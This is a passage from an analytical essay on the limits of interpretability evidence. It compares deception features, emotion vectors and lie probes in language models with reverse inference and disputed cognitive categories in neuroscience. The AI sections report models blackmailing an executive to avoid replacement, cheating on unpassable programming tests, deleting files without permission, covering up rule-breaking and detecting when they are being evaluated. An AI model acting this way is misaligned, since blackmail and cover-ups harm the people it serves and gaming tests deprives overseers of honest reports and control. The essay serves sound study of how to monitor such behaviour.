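The behaviour in the system card was rarer still. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. An alarm set at the top 1% of a reference set will also go off on about 1% of similar ordinary transcripts, which limits its Bayes factor to about 100 however sensitive the feature is. If one transcript in a million contained a cover-up, at most about one alarm in 10,000 would be right. Monitoring 50 unrelated features at this threshold would produce at least one false alarm on about 40% of ordinary transcripts. This many false alarms is tolerable if the alarms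 are used only to choose which transcripts to read, as in Anthropic's search, and if something can filter those transcripts before they reach a person.

The rarity of deception matters much less in the episodes that Anthropic studied closely, because the researchers already knew that the model had broken a rule. But the 1% rate doesn't apply to those episodes either, because the rival hypothesis is that the model was producing text about hiding things and the features responded to that subject matter. If the feature fires on 80% of such text, comparing the two hypotheses, as Machery recommends, gives a Bayes factor of 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the feature's activity would raise the probability of deception from 50% to 53%.

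A feature can have both of these rates at once. If 1% of all transcripts contain writing about deception and the feature fires on 80% of them, those transcripts account for four-fifths of its false alarms. Its average false-alarm rate on ordinary transcripts would still look low, because most of them have nothing to do with deception.

Several active features may not be much stronger evidence than one, because features for concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion are likely to respond to many of the same passages. If the second feature fires whenever the first one does, it adds no evidence. If two features were independent and each had a Bayes factor of 90, their combined factor would be 8,100, enough to raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 45%. The verbalizer isn't fully independent of the features either, since it works from activations of the same model.

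### The emotion vectors

Another Anthropic study from the same month has much more evidence from interventions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that stand for emotions in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and told it never to use the word or a direct synonym. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, starting from the fiftieth token, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed the main patterns of variation that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. They call the resulting directions emotion vectors.

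The team tested whether the vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary by changing a single number in an otherwise fixed message. In one example, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose, but only in the later layers. Since only the number changed, the difference in activity must come from what the dose means in context.

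The team then steered with the vectors in a test where the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. Adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to zero, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail less common, so the results don't simply reflect a shift towards negative emotion. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. In one example of cheating, the model's writing showed no sign of desperation.

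These experiments support a causal claim about the vectors, although whether steering can show what a component implements is a separate question. They don't show that the model is desperate whenever the "desperate" vector is active. In one blackmail transcript, the vector's activation rose sharply while the model was reading an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his secret, so the desperation in that passage was the executive's. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant alike. Most of the strong activations they found in training transcripts came from passages where the task called for an emotional tone or where the model was reading emotional material. The rival hypothesis in the calculation above is therefore often true when these vectors are active.

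The team also looked for a lasting emotional state, one that would be present even when a character was hiding an emotion or talking about something else. They trained a classifier on such dialogues to choose among 15 emotions. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, compared with less than 7% for guessing. Many studies would have counted this as a success. But when the team ran the classifier on a large collection of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little recognizable emotional content. The team concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They didn't rule out a lasting state, which the model might represent in a way their methods would miss.

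Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", by which they mean patterns of behaviour modelled on those of emotional humans and driven by representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that it feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), Goldenberg objects that even "functional" goes too far, because in animals an emotion reorganizes attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the vectors only alter the model's output. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the results as evidence about emotion concepts and not about complete emotions. These critics don't dispute that the vectors affect behaviour, and they disagree with Anthropic largely over what should be called an "emotion".

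A vector's name matters when people use it to predict behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, adding the "calm" vector made Sonnet 4.5 behave better. In the system card, Anthropic reports that adding "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors to an early version of Mythos Preview made it more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, because it deliberated less before acting. Adding vectors for frustration and paranoia made it more cautious. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different models and situations, but they show that an active "calm" or "relaxed" vector isn't a general sign of safe behaviour.

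### What a successful probe shows

Neuroscientists also train classifiers on brain activity. If a classifier can read some information from a pattern of activity, they often take this as strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein call this assumption the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. A classifier can exploit any difference between two sets of recordings, including differences that have no effect on the rest of the brain. One defence of the dictum is that a linear classifier only adds up weighted inputs, which a neuron could also do. But this shows only that a neuron could read the information, not that any neuron does. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein think decoding is better evidence when it is tied to behaviour.

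Daniel Weiskopf argued in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* (2021) that classifiers don't solve the problem of reverse inference. A classifier trained to tell pain from working memory will output one of those two labels even for a person who is doing neither.

Probes of language models face the same objections. One is that a probe may succeed because it is good at learning, not because of anything the network has computed. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing for this with a control task, in which they assigned arbitrary labels to words and trained probes to predict them. A probe can do this only by memorizing the labels. If it does almost as well on the control task as on a real property such as part of speech, its success on the real property is weak evidence about what the network has computed.

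A probe can pass this check and still show less than it seems to, because the words in the text may be enough on their own to identify the answer. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. He averaged the vectors of the words in each text, which discards word order and involves no language model. For emotions, he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with Anthropic's instructions, including the ban on naming the emotion. On topics held back from training, the averaged vectors picked the right emotion for 41–51% of stories, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Even without the word "grief", a story about grief contains many of the words that usually appear near it.

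The ban on naming the emotion is therefore a weaker control than it looks. The result doesn't show that Claude's emotion vectors respond only to vocabulary, and Barenholtz doesn't claim it does. Averaged word vectors couldn't account for the Tylenol result, where almost all the words stay the same, and they have no bearing on steering. He expects these two kinds of test to give the best evidence about the model itself. Sofroniew and colleagues had anticipated part of his finding, since they expected a simple word-based model to arrange the emotions similarly.

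Barenholtz ran a similar comparison on geography. Earlier researchers had trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations for their names, and took the results as evidence that it had a model of the world. Their probes of the Llama-2 models accounted for about 90% of the variation in location, while averaged word vectors accounted for 50–59%. Much of the language model's advantage came from putting places in the right country, and it ordered places within a country poorly. When Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on a fifth, every method did worse than guessing the fifth continent's average position. A map should have supported better predictions for a new continent, so the probes may have learned which words go with which country.

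### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis identified active voxels because the researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. If 10,000 unrelated measurements each have a 5% chance of looking significant, about 500 will.

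*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Its example is BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. When this network processes 300 film reviews, several patterns in its activations correlate with whether a review is positive or negative, at the usual 5% significance threshold. A simple probe also predicts the reviews' sentiment better than chance. Other researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks from saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered), sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits.

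Correcting for the number of tests removes chance correlations, but a probe may still succeed on a random network, because the network turns different words into different activations. If positive reviews contain "wonderful" more often than negative ones, a probe can learn to recognize the activations that "wonderful" produces. The probe has then found real information about sentiment, but that information was already in the text, and the network did nothing to work it out. *The Dead Salmons* describes this as a mismatch in which researchers measure whether a probe can read a concept but report that the network computes it.

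As a remedy, it proposes running the same analysis on randomized copies of the network and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly better result. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the 5% level, since a trained network that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. Researchers can also randomize only some of the layers, or shuffle the labels they are trying to predict. Neuroscientists can shuffle labels too, but they have no randomized copies of a brain for comparison.

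Comparing the concealment features with those of an untrained network would show whether similar features appear there and respond to the same passages. Even if none did, the comparison wouldn't show that the model knows it is concealing something. A trained network surely learns a good deal about concealment from its training text, and a feature could reflect only that knowledge. Testing this possibility requires a trained model that is processing text about concealment without concealing anything itself.

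### Probes for lying

Studies of deception often include the topic of deception in the experiment itself. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked two language models to judge factual statements as true or false. They prompted the models to be honest in one condition, and in another described the model as "a dishonest AI assistant" that "must always be deceptive". On simple statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model made by Meta, fell from 97% to 10%, so it was clearly following the instruction. Many sparse-autoencoder features also changed between the two conditions, most of all in the early and middle layers.

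The researchers describe these changes as signatures of deception. But only one of the prompts contains the words "dishonest" and "deceptive", and some features may have responded to those words. The roughly one statement in ten that Llama still judged correctly could help separate the two explanations. In those cases, the model had received the same instruction but didn't follow it, so a feature that tracks lying should be less active than one that tracks the prompt.

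In other work the label is doubtful. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, gave a small model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden and then asked what the word was. They counted any answer that didn't reveal the word as deceptive. By this standard, a model that openly declines to share the secret is deceiving the user, although most people would say it is keeping a confidence as instructed. They began with words such as "private" and "hidden", traced connected features through the network and kept those that changed the outcome when steered. This left 112 "deception features", though they note that there is no standard definition of such a feature.

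Steering with the ten most common features had a large but uneven effect. Subtracting them made the model reveal the word in every case where it had been keeping the secret. Adding them made it keep the secret in only 21% of the cases where it had been revealing the word, and made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been keeping the secret. This resembles the two-sided effect of Anthropic's risky-code feature, though the steering was so strong that it may simply have disrupted the model. Lim and colleagues also steered with random groups of their other deception features, and the comparison shows that the ten are unusually influential within that set, but not that features unrelated to secrecy would have had less effect.

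A more demanding test is whether a probe trained on one kind of lie can detect another. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on examples that included direct fabrications and tested them on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. They also measured recall, the share of lies that the probe catches at its normal threshold. The results for the simplest type of probe were:

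| Kind of lie | AUROC, early layer | AUROC, later layer | Recall, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping up a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 99% |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 10% |
| Giving a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 76% |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0% |

The probe was fairly good at detecting a false identity. For denials of dangerous knowledge it was reliably wrong, giving honest answers the higher score about 87% of the time. The original benchmark study found much the same with a different model. The third row shows why recall can mislead. The probe caught 76% of those lies, but an AUROC of 0.31 means that honest answers usually scored higher, so it probably flagged an even larger share of the honest answers.

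Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial in opposite ways. The probe may instead have learned something that accompanies fabrication, such as a willingness to give detailed answers, which would be missing when a model denies knowing something. They acknowledge that the gap between their training examples and the tests probably contributed. When they trained and tested a probe on the same kind of lie, using the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 1. The activations therefore contain information that separates each kind of lie from honest answers, but what separates them for one kind doesn't reliably do so for another.

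More varied training examples didn't solve the problem. The researchers compared probes trained on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or all three, and training on all three was never best. Sparse-autoencoder features didn't help much either. On Google's Gemma-2-27B, probes that used them did about as well as probes that used the raw activations, and slightly worse on average on denials of dangerous knowledge. This matters for the system card because it suggests that sparse features don't automatically isolate a general signal for deception that ordinary probes miss.

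### Measuring how selective a feature is

Poldrack had to estimate the selectivity of Broca's area from experiments others had published. With a language model, researchers can choose their own comparisons. They can run the model on crime novels, security manuals and plans for a surprise party, and count how often a concealment feature fires on each. If features are the right units to study, researchers can measure selectivity directly.

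Some published figures come close to this. Anthropic used its verbalizer to look for signs that Mythos Preview recognized when it was being tested. After excluding test conversations that openly mentioned evaluation, it found such signs in the model's activations or writing in 7.6% of turns. In real programming sessions, it found them in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or about 0.26%. The ratio of these rates gives a Bayes factor of about 29 for the hypothesis that a turn with such signs comes from a test.

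That number is less impressive than it looks, because many of the tests put the model in dramatic moral situations, while the real sessions were mostly routine programming. The verbalizer may have been responding partly to the drama, and Anthropic accepts that false signs could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. A better comparison would use real conversations that are as fraught as the tests. Anthropic also built a separate probe for test awareness, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's.

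The numerator, how often a feature fires when a model is deceptive, is harder to measure. Researchers need transcripts that they know to be deceptive without relying on the feature. They can get these by telling a model to lie, or by comparing its answers with what it says elsewhere. But a probe that catches 99% of one kind of lie can catch almost none of another, so a rate measured on one set of transcripts may not apply to the next. Testing the system card's claim would require transcripts from models that are aware of deceiving someone, and from models that produce the same kind of text without being aware of it. Researchers would have to decide what distinguishes the two before they could collect examples of each.

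## Why do neuroscientists dispute the categories they map onto the brain?

To calculate how strongly brain activity indicates "language" or "pain", researchers first have to sort experiments under those names. Some neuroscientists think many of the names are wrong. According to Klein, the most radical of them compare psychology's categories to those of medieval alchemy, which mostly divided the world wrongly and were right only by luck. Others want to keep most of the categories and use brain data to find and remove the bad ones. Both groups start from problems with subtracting one scan from another, the basic method of brain mapping.

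### What subtraction assumes

Subtracting a control task isolates a mental process only if adding that process leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers call this assumption pure insertion.

*From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2015) gives a simple case where subtracting one condition from another probably fails to isolate a mental process. In one condition people just watch pictures appear, and in the other they press a button whenever a new picture appears. Subtracting the first from the second should leave the activity for planning and making a movement. But people who have to respond will also watch the screen more closely, which may change activity in visual areas, and researchers would wrongly attribute that change to the movement. Using a single task and varying its difficulty doesn't avoid the problem. If researchers ask people to remember more and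 more items, the load on memory goes up, but some people will also get upset as they start to fail.

Researchers can test pure insertion by varying two things independently and scanning people in all four combinations, which is called a factorial design. Suppose people see either patches of colour or objects, and either look at them silently or name them. The numbers below are made up, and stand for the activity of one brain region:

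| | Colours | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | 10 | 12 |
| Naming | 10 | 15 |

Seeing an object instead of a colour adds 2, and naming a colour instead of just viewing it adds nothing. If pure insertion held, naming an object would give 10 + 2 + 0 = 12, but the actual value is 15. The extra 3 is an interaction, an effect that appears only when people both recognize an object and retrieve its name. A researcher who used only colours would therefore conclude that the region has nothing to do with naming, while one who used only objects would conclude that it does.

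In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) found that retrieving the sound of a name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal cortex, in the lower part of the temporal lobe. But it strongly changed the region's response to objects. They argued that a full description of what a region does should include its interactions as well as its activations.

Fifteen years later, Friston and Price wrote in *Modules and brain mapping* that their "first misconception" was believing they could attribute extra activity to the added process. By then, slightly more brain-imaging papers mentioned an interaction (1,854) than subtraction (1,615), according to a search of the medical literature. Subtraction is still common, though. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to measuring brain activity with light, presents it as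 a useful starting point and recommends several control conditions.

Subtraction also has some successes. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* describes a patient, JB, with a selective deficit in short-term memory for speech sounds, and argues from her case that the logic of subtraction works for this kind of memory. It leaves open whether the logic also works for processing meaning, or for the executive functions that plan and control behaviour. Pure insertion seems to be a reasonable assumption for some processes and a bad one for others, and researchers can't tell from a single subtraction which kind they are studying.

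### One region, many processes

Price and Friston raised a problem in 2005 that would remain even if every subtraction worked perfectly. Five years earlier, Laurent Cohen and colleagues had found that a patch of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, was more active when people saw words than when they saw checkerboards. They concluded that it identifies the visual forms of words, and it is now widely known as the visual word form area. Price and Friston pointed out that the same area also becomes active when people name pictures, name patches of colour, decide how to use an object, or read braille. Both parts of the label are therefore doubtful, since the area is active when people read by touch and when they see things that aren't words.

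The word area is not unusual. Poldrack and Yarkoni list studies that found activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, during pain, body awareness, error monitoring, sustained attention, speech sound processing and several other things. In a 2010 review of 1,469 imaging experiments, the philosopher Michael Anderson tried to measure how common such overlap is. He found that a typical region of cortex was active in tasks from nine of eleven domains, including vision, emotion, language, mathematics and reasoning. He calls this neural reuse, and thinks that evolution and learning tend to put existing circuits to new uses instead of building new ones. His regions were large, which makes overlap more likely, but most regions were still active in several domains when he divided the cortex into about a thousand pieces.

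Price and Friston argued that a region only appears to do many things because the available psychological labels are too specific, and that researchers should look for the one function that explains all of its activity. For the word area, they suggested "sensorimotor integration", or combining what people perceive with what they do. With the right labels, researchers could predict which region a function would activate, and could safely use reverse inference to identify the function from activity in the region.

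Klein's *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (2012) illustrates this idea with a computing example. Many operating systems include a routine for Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies. An image program uses the routine to find fine detail to discard, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. At a more abstract level, the routine does the same thing every time, though someone who knew only these uses might think it does two unrelated things.

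Klein doubts that brain regions will generally be like this. His counterexample is a truck's piston, which normally helps to drive the truck forward but slows it down by compressing air when the driver uses the engine brake. The most general description of the piston's job is that it speeds the truck up, slows it down or keeps it steady, which is true of everything under the hood. "Sensorimotor integration" has the same weakness, since nearly all of the cortex does it. The label doesn't explain why this region responds when people read, and it's hard to think of a theory of reading that it would rule out. Price and Friston can make reverse inference certain this way, but only by making the conclusion almost uninformative.

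### One process, many regions

The mismatch also runs the other way, because people can sometimes do the same thing with different parts of the brain, which biologists call degeneracy. Friston and Price describe three patients with damage to the left side of the brain. Two had damage in only one of two places, the parietal cortex or the area around the putamen and insula, and could read normally. The third had damage in both and could not. Friston and Price conclude that reading has two pathways and that either is enough. Scans of healthy readers fit this conclusion, since people with more activity in the putamen tended to have less in the parietal cortex.

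Degeneracy makes brain damage much harder to interpret. Suppose each of two regions is damaged in 20% of patients, and that damage to one is independent of damage to the other. If reading needs both regions, the share of patients who have trouble reading is:

1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36

If either region is enough, it is only:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

In the second situation, a researcher who studied only patients with damage to one region each would find no reading problems and might wrongly conclude that neither region is involved in reading. To see that they are, the researcher needs patients with damage to both.

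Neither kind of mismatch would surprise a psychologist who thinks of tasks as combinations of simpler operations. Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez pointed out in 1993 that there is no "tennis forehand area" in the brain. To hit a forehand, people have to track a ball, judge distance, keep their balance and swing an arm. Other tasks use these operations too, so the regions that carry them out will be active in many tasks. Anderson's nine domains out of eleven could therefore arise because vision, mathematics and language tasks share many components. The overlap would be more troubling if the simple operations themselves shared regions, but to check this, researchers would need to know which operations each task involves.

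### Every task label contains a theory

Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers whose title or abstract contained "working memory task". Most of the researchers probably meant this as a plain description, but the phrase implies that the task isolates a process called working memory. In 99 cases the phrase was "N-back working memory task". In an N-back task, people watch a series of items and respond when one matches the item shown a certain number of steps earlier. Other researchers have seriously questioned whether the N-back task measures working memory.

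How researchers interpret a scan can also depend on how they classify the tasks. Klein's best example is a dispute over faces. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that part of the fusiform gyrus was more active when people looked at faces than at houses, and took this as evidence for a specialized face-processing module. Alumit Ishai and colleagues made the same comparison but saw recognizing faces and recognizing houses as two versions of one process, so they took the difference in activity to show how that process deals with different inputs. The two teams disagreed about whether people were doing one task or two, and the difference between the scans couldn't settle that.

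Research on bilingual people has a similar problem. Some studies find that prefrontal activity differs when people process the grammar of their second language rather than their first. The brain may represent the two languages differently, or it may use the same circuits for both, but less efficiently for the second.

Klein, Carrie Figdor and Daniel Burnston have all argued that researchers can't separate an ontology of mental processes from an ontology of tasks. In *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2022), Burnston describes the usual view that categories such as memory and attention are real kinds that explain behaviour and occur as neural activity, and that tasks simply measure them. If the task categories already assume which processes exist, an experiment that uses them is a poor test of whether those processes exist.

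### Why the brain can't settle the matter by itself

*Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) argues that it is circular to use neural mechanisms to settle disputes about cognitive categories. Under this approach, two tasks measure the same capacity only if they engage the same neural mechanism. The paper identifies three problems that sustain the circularity.

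The first, which they call the operationalization problem, is how researchers can know that a task measures the capacity that interests them. Psychologists use both the stop-signal task and the Simon task to measure response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action. In a stop-signal task, people press a key when they see, say, a face, unless a signal tells them to stop. In a Simon task, they may have to respond with the left hand to something on the right of the screen, which is harder than using the right hand. But the Simon task could equally be a test of choosing between responses. Similar results from the two tasks would be reassuring only if researchers already had reason to think both measure the same thing.

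Looking for a shared mechanism raises the abstraction problem, which is how much detail to include when deciding whether two mechanisms are the same. A lodestone and an electromagnet are the same kind of thing if we care about whether they attract iron, but not if we care about how they become magnetic. Neuroscientists face the same choice with theories of how expectations help people see. On one theory, the brain suppresses the signals it expected and passes on only the surprising ones. On another, it sharpens the expected signals so that they prevail over the alternatives. In both theories, expectations help people make sense of a noisy image, but they have opposite effects on the expected signal. Whether these count as one mechanism or two depends on what researchers want to explain.

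The boundary problem is deciding where a mechanism ends. An electromagnet doesn't work without electricity, but it isn't clear whether the power supply is part of the magnet or just something it needs. If the brain sharpens an expected image until it is stronger than competing images, the competing images could be part of the mechanism or part of the background. In practice, neuroscientists decide what belongs to a mechanism by comparing a task with a control task. But then they are again relying on their choice of tasks, which the mechanism was supposed to justify.

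Francken and colleagues don't think the circle is hopeless, because researchers can use different tasks each time they go round it. For example, a later experiment by Peter Kok and colleagues used sounds to lead people to expect particular striped patterns, and its results favoured the sharpening theory. Similarly, physicists studying temperature began with the feeling of heat, used it to judge the first thermometers, and eventually trusted thermometers more than the feeling. The circle does prevent researchers from reading the right categories directly off brain data, but that doesn't show that the existing categories are right, and Francken and colleagues expect them to change.

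### Attempts to repair the categories

In 2010 Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues tested four of psychology's categories against published brain data: response selection, response inhibition, working memory and task switching. Theories of cognitive control treat these as distinct processes. The researchers collected experiments from the BrainMap database that were meant to isolate each process, then measured how well a classifier could tell each pair apart by their patterns of brain activity. As a check, they included language tasks done by bilingual people, which the classifier easily separated from all four.

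Klein reports that most of the processes had fairly distinct patterns, but task switching was significantly harder to tell apart from the rest. He thinks this is some reason to drop it from the list. It may instead be a real process that the available tasks fail to isolate, and Lenartowicz and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the result. Even the processes that the classifier could tell apart don't have regions of their own. Their patterns overlapped a good deal, and the classifier could distinguish them only as whole patterns.

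A single test of this kind is not enough, because a category can be closely associated with a region and still be hard to distinguish from related categories. When Luke Chang and colleagues used Neurosynth to find which processes activity in the anterior insula best predicts, task switching and response inhibition were both near the top.

Poldrack and colleagues have also been building the Cognitive Atlas, a public database that lists mental processes and tasks and records which tasks are supposed to measure which processes. It makes researchers' assumptions explicit so that others can test them, but listing a process doesn't show that it is real. Matching tasks to complex processes is difficult. Researchers can easily agree that people pressed a button, but they often disagree about whether a task involves selective attention or working memory.

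A more ambitious approach is to combine brain scans from many laboratories and test which labels a classifier can predict in a study it has never seen. Schwartz, Thirion and Varoquaux (2013) tried this with 19 studies in *Mapping cognitive ontologies to and from the brain*. They found that brain maps from the same study tended to resemble each other more than maps that shared a label, so unless researchers guarded against this, a classifier could score well just by recognizing the study.

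Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, expanded the collection to 30 studies, with 837 people and 196 experimental conditions. They labelled each condition with several terms, such as "visual", "faces" and "right hand". Their system learned to separate closely related terms, such as faces from places, then combined the results to predict which terms applied to a scan. To check that it wasn't just recognizing studies, they trained it on 27 studies, tested it on the other three, and repeated this 100 times with different selections.

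The method did better than standard classifiers and Neurosynth. It linked faces, places, words, human voices and hand movements to plausible regions, many of which earlier researchers had already identified. It linked the term "language" to a network on the left side of the brain that included Broca's area. It failed for looking at digits, where it predicted poorly and found no meaningful region, which the team blamed on a lack of suitable data.

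These are mostly labels for what people saw, heard or did, and few psychologists dispute that seeing a face differs from moving a hand. The contested categories, such as attention and cognitive control, were too rare in the data for the team to test. The link between a term and a region is also weaker than it looks. The system tests whether activity in one place helps to predict a term given the activity everywhere else, so a region could help to predict "words" and still be active in many tasks that don't involve words.

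The results also depend on which terms the researchers include. The atlas links "calculation" to part of the cerebellum that other studies had linked to working memory. Mental arithmetic relies heavily on working memory, but the list had no term for it, so "calculation" may have taken its place. The atlas also links the amygdala to faces, and the team suggests this may be for a similar reason, since faces provoke emotions and the list had no term for those. Varoquaux and Poldrack (2018), in *Predictive models avoid excessive reductionism in cognitive neuroimaging*, call this a "chicken-and-egg problem", because researchers need an ontology to analyse brain data, but the data should help shape the ontology.

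Mental processes that seem unrelated can also produce similar brain activity. Varoquaux and Poldrack describe an experiment in which André Knops and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from parietal activity whether people were moving their eyes left or right. When the researchers applied it to people doing mental arithmetic, it tended to label addition as a rightward movement and subtraction as a leftward one. Traditional lists of mental processes would not group addition with looking right. The result suggests that the two share some operation, though the classifier can't show what it is.

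Two later projects tried to derive the categories from data. In 2019 Ian Eisenberg and colleagues gave a large group of people many of the tasks and questionnaires that psychologists use to measure self-regulation, without scanning anyone's brain. Task scores had little relation to questionnaire scores. The questionnaires were modestly useful for predicting things about people's lives, but the tasks mostly weren't. The team concluded that self-regulation isn't a coherent category, although they did find reliable traits within each type of measure. This probably damages a category more than failing to find its place in the brain would, because the supposed measures of one thing don't agree with each other.

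In 2021 Elizabeth Beam and colleagues grouped brain structures with the terms that tend to accompany them in neuroimaging articles. The resulting links held up better in new articles than links based on the leading expert frameworks in neuroscience and psychiatry. Some of the groups still got familiar names, such as memory, reward and language. This is some evidence that those categories are useful, but it doesn't show that researchers starting afresh would arrive at them again, because the people who wrote the articles already thought in those terms.

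### The case for selective regions

Kanwisher and Evelina Fedorenko think much of the apparent overlap between functions comes from the way researchers analyse scans. The position of a functional region differs from person to person. When researchers average scans from many people, a region that responds only to language in each person can blur into a neighbour that responds to something else, and the average will seem to show one region responding to both.

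In 2011 Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Kanwisher avoided this by finding the language regions separately in each person, using a localizer that compared sentences with lists of non-words. They then tested those regions with arithmetic, working memory, cognitive control and music, which other researchers had most often claimed to share regions with language, and found little or no response to any of them. The next year, Fedorenko, John Duncan and Kanwisher reported that Broca's area contains parts selective for language right beside parts that respond to many kinds of difficult task.

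This could explain why Poldrack's estimate for Broca's area was so low. A cube 20 mm wide, placed at the same coordinates in everyone, would probably include both kinds of tissue. It would then be active in many tasks unrelated to language, even if some of the tissue inside it responded only to language.

The experiments also come close to meeting Yarkoni's demand that researchers test a region against the main alternatives in the literature, which the work on pain in the cingulate had failed to do. Some untested activity could still engage the language regions. And a region that responds only to language may carry out any of several operations that language requires, so its selectivity doesn't show which one.

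Kanwisher argues that a limited number of functions, among them recognizing faces and thinking about other people's thoughts, have regions of their own, while other parts of the brain are much more general. If she is right, Anderson's figures describe the average region well but not these specialized ones. The case for revising the categories is then stronger for some than for others. Researchers can repeatedly find something in the brain that corresponds to "faces" and "language", but nobody has shown this for "task switching".

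### Networks, contexts and pluralism

Klein instead responds to the overlap by proposing that researchers first find out which networks go with which tasks, and only then ask what each region contributes, since regions always work together. He applied this approach to moral judgment and found that the regions most consistently active in moral decisions are also active when people imagine themselves in someone else's position. He concluded that moral reasoning is one form of a more general social ability, and that Greene's different kinds of dilemma place different demands on a single network instead of engaging separate systems. His argument is also a reverse inference, though from a network instead of a region, and he accepts that such informal arguments have limits.

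There is good evidence that a region's activity depends on the rest of the network. Friston and Price describe a patient with damage to the left putamen whose left precentral cortex, a region involved in articulating speech, was undamaged. Activity in the precentral cortex was abnormally low when the patient successfully read words aloud, but normal when the patient named objects. They think the putamen drives this region during reading but not during naming. A researcher who looked only at the precentral cortex could not explain why its activity was normal in one task and abnormal in the other.

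Contextualists conclude that researchers should stop looking for a single function that a region performs in every context. Burnston defended this view in a 2016 paper with evidence from vision. Textbooks describe the area MT as a region for perceiving motion, but it also carries information about depth. Burnston argues that MT represents motion in some contexts and something else in others, and that a theory that specifies those contexts is a good theory of localization. Such a theory avoids uninformative labels like "sensorimotor integration".

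Contextualism also allows a safe form of reverse inference. If a region performs a certain function in a certain context, and a new task belongs to that context, researchers can infer that the region is performing that function. Klein points out that it is hard to know whether the new task belongs to the context, since researchers might be badly wrong about which contexts exist. Contextualism therefore needs a good classification of tasks as much as the older approach did. It also needs researchers to specify the contexts in advance, because otherwise they can explain any unexpected activity by saying that the context must have changed.

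Francken (2025), in *How to build a cognitive ontology*, proposes to start by classifying behaviour. She would weigh several criteria to find the best classification, and she expects this method to replace broad concepts with narrower ones tied to particular contexts.

Pluralists accept that there may be several good ways to divide up the mind. Biologists already use overlapping classifications for different purposes, and Francken and colleagues see no reason why neuroscientists shouldn't do the same. Someone who wants to predict behaviour might treat the two theories of expectation as describing one process, while someone developing a drug might need to distinguish them. Francken and colleagues add that a legitimate category still has to fit the causes at work in the brain.

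Klein wonders whether pluralism would dissolve the dispute over how the brain processes faces, in which one side describes a module and the other describes a specialized part of a wider system. I doubt it would dissolve the dispute completely, because the two descriptions can lead to different predictions.

If damage to the face region left people unable to recognize faces but able to recognize everything else, that would favour the claim that the region is a face module, whatever the researcher's purpose.

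### What the argument for revision has to assume

The argument for replacing psychology's categories is that they are wrong because they don't line up with brain regions. This assumes that the right categories would line up, with one function for each region and one region for each function. Viola, in *Carving Mind at Brain's Joints*, traces this assumption back to phrenology, the nineteenth-century practice of reading people's characters from the shape of their skulls. He describes two alternatives. One is to accept that a function can involve many regions and a region can serve many functions, and the other is to rethink what should be matched with what.

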